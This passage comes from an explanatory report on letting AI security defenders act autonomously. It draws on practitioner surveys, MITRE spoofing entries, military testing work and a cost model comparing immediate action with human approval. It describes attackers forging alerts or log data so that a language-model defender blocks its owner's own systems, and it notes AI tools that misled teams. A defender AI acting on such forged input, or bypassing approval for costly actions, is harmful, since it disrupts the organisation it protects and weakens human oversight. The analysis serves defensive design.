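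It is not clear that organisations are granting more autonomy. In Lemon's survey, the share of respondents with fully automated response fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Lemon attributes the fall to caution about false positives and disruption, but with about 300 respondents the difference could easily be chance. 47% of respondents expect a significant increase in automation over the next few years, and 37% expect a moderate one.

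### What practitioners worry about

Most of the worries in these surveys are about accidental mistakes rather than ones caused by forged inputs. In Lemon's survey, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. But only 43% used the false positive rate to measure their team's performance, and in Bromiley's survey 17% tracked it as a formal measure of their AI. An owner who doesn't measure false positives has little basis for deciding when a block is worth the risk.

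About two thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Thirty-seven percent would trust AI to handle incident response without a person, but only 30% would trust it to confirm on its own that a threat is real. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an automatic response can't be more reliable than the judgement that triggers it.

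Darktrace's respondents were also inconsistent. Although 89% said they had good visibility into their AI's reasoning, 74% were limiting its autonomy until it could explain itself better.

In Bromiley's survey, 42% of respondents selected "adversarial attacks on AI models" when asked which AI-enabled attacks they had observed or experienced. That is hard to reconcile with the small number of documented cases. Some respondents may have counted suspected attacks or attempts to manipulate an ordinary chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence that attackers often turn automated defenders against their owners.

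In a survey of 500 security professionals that Rapid7 (2026) commissioned from the research firm Omdia, 41% worried about relying too heavily on AI. Rapid7 describes the danger as analysts deferring to AI when an experienced person would have caught its mistake. HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey* describes a poll of more than 100 people at a 2026 security conference, in which 77% wanted AI tools with human oversight but only 32% had clear rules for using them.

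### Threat catalogues and official advice

Public catalogues of attack methods include forged input. MITRE's catalogue for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations, has an entry called *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020). An attacker can send false readings to make a process look normal while something is wrong, or report a fake fault to distract operators from the real problem. The entry's example is an attack on the Maroochy water system in Australia, in which someone used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and the central computer.

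MITRE's *Spoofing* reproduces an entry from SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. The entry describes something closer to self-inflicted denial of service. A spacecraft often has to act without waiting for people on the ground. If its software accepts forged sensor readings or time signals, the spacecraft may fire its thrusters, change its power settings or enter a protective mode that interrupts its work. The attacker doesn't need to alter the software, because its normal rules produce these responses to the forged data.

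A catalogue entry shows that specialists consider an attack plausible enough to plan for, but not how often it happens or works. These two entries also cover control equipment in general and do not show that anyone has used the method against an automated defender.

For industrial systems, MITRE recommends verifying who sent each message, allowing connections only from known machines, separating important equipment from the rest of the network, and comparing readings with an independent source. It also warns that inaccurate filters could block valid reports and cause operators to miss a real fault.

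The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has supported work on testing autonomous defenders before using them on military networks. QinetiQ, the defence company that developed the testing process, described it in 2025. Evaluators first measure how well users can do their tasks with no attack and no defender, then add attackers and the defender. They also run the defender with no attack under way, so any harm to the users' tasks must come from the defender. QinetiQ says the armed forces still need criteria for deciding whether a defender is safe enough to accept.

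*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), an article in *The Cyber Defense Review*, presents the views of four researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute rather than official US policy. They based their analysis on the literature, their experience and three months of weekly discussions. They argue that AI agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them, and that the problem sustains itself because organisations don't deploy agents they can't trust, so nobody gains the experience needed to write good rules for them.

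One recommended guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", advises against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to take consequential actions. A language-model defender that reads logs and controls a firewall has all three. It can hardly do its job without reading private telemetry, some of which an attacker may have written. The power to act is therefore the easiest of the three to remove, but supporters of faster automated response want to keep it.

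### Speed or approval

Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it is time to let AI "off the leash" so that defenders can respond at machine speed. The best reason is that a person may respond too late. According to Kohgadai, analysts take an average of 55 minutes to get to an alert and then about 75 minutes to investigate it. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they entered, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Containment can add further delay. In a survey by the research firm CyberEdge, reported by SecurityBrief UK, only 17% of organisations could isolate a compromised workload in near real time, and 51% needed hours or longer.

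However, most of the delay in Kohgadai's figures comes from waiting and investigating. If software has already gathered the evidence, an analyst on duty might approve or refuse an action within a minute or two. That could be fast enough to stop an average intruder, but not the fastest. Lohn and colleagues add that stealing large files takes time and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection.

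The best reason to require approval is that automatic action lets anyone who can forge a convincing alert choose what gets cut off. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that a wrong defensive action could disrupt friendly systems or create gaps an attacker could use. Approval is imperfect, since people in experiments often approved harmful requests, but it gives the organisation a chance to notice that an action would cut off its own name server.

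Dotterrer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for offensive operations. If people check every action, the agent loses its speed, but if they check too rarely, errors accumulate. They suggest that agents could ask for help when their confidence is low. That approach would work poorly against forged alerts, because a good forgery makes the defender more confident. Basing approval requirements on how much harm a mistake could do avoids this weakness.

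We can extend the earlier formula to compare acting at once with asking first. Suppose 20% of real attackers do their damage while the defender waits, and the approver allows every correct action but refuses only 75% of wrong ones. As before, p is the probability that an alert is real, B the benefit of stopping a real attack and C the cost of a wrong block. The average gain is pB − (1 − p)C from acting at once and 0.8pB − 0.25(1 − p)C from asking first.

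| Target | p | B | C | Acting at once | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Vital server | 0.8 | 80 | 500 | −36 | 26 |
| Server that holds every password | 0.8 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,255 |
| The same server during a flood of forged alerts | 0.15 | 2,000 | 500 | −125 | 134 |

With these illustrative numbers, the defender should isolate the laptop immediately but ask before isolating the vital server. It should also isolate the password server immediately, because that server is so valuable to an intruder, until forgeries make most of the alerts false. An owner could therefore let the defender isolate the password server once without approval, but require a person to approve any further isolation that day.
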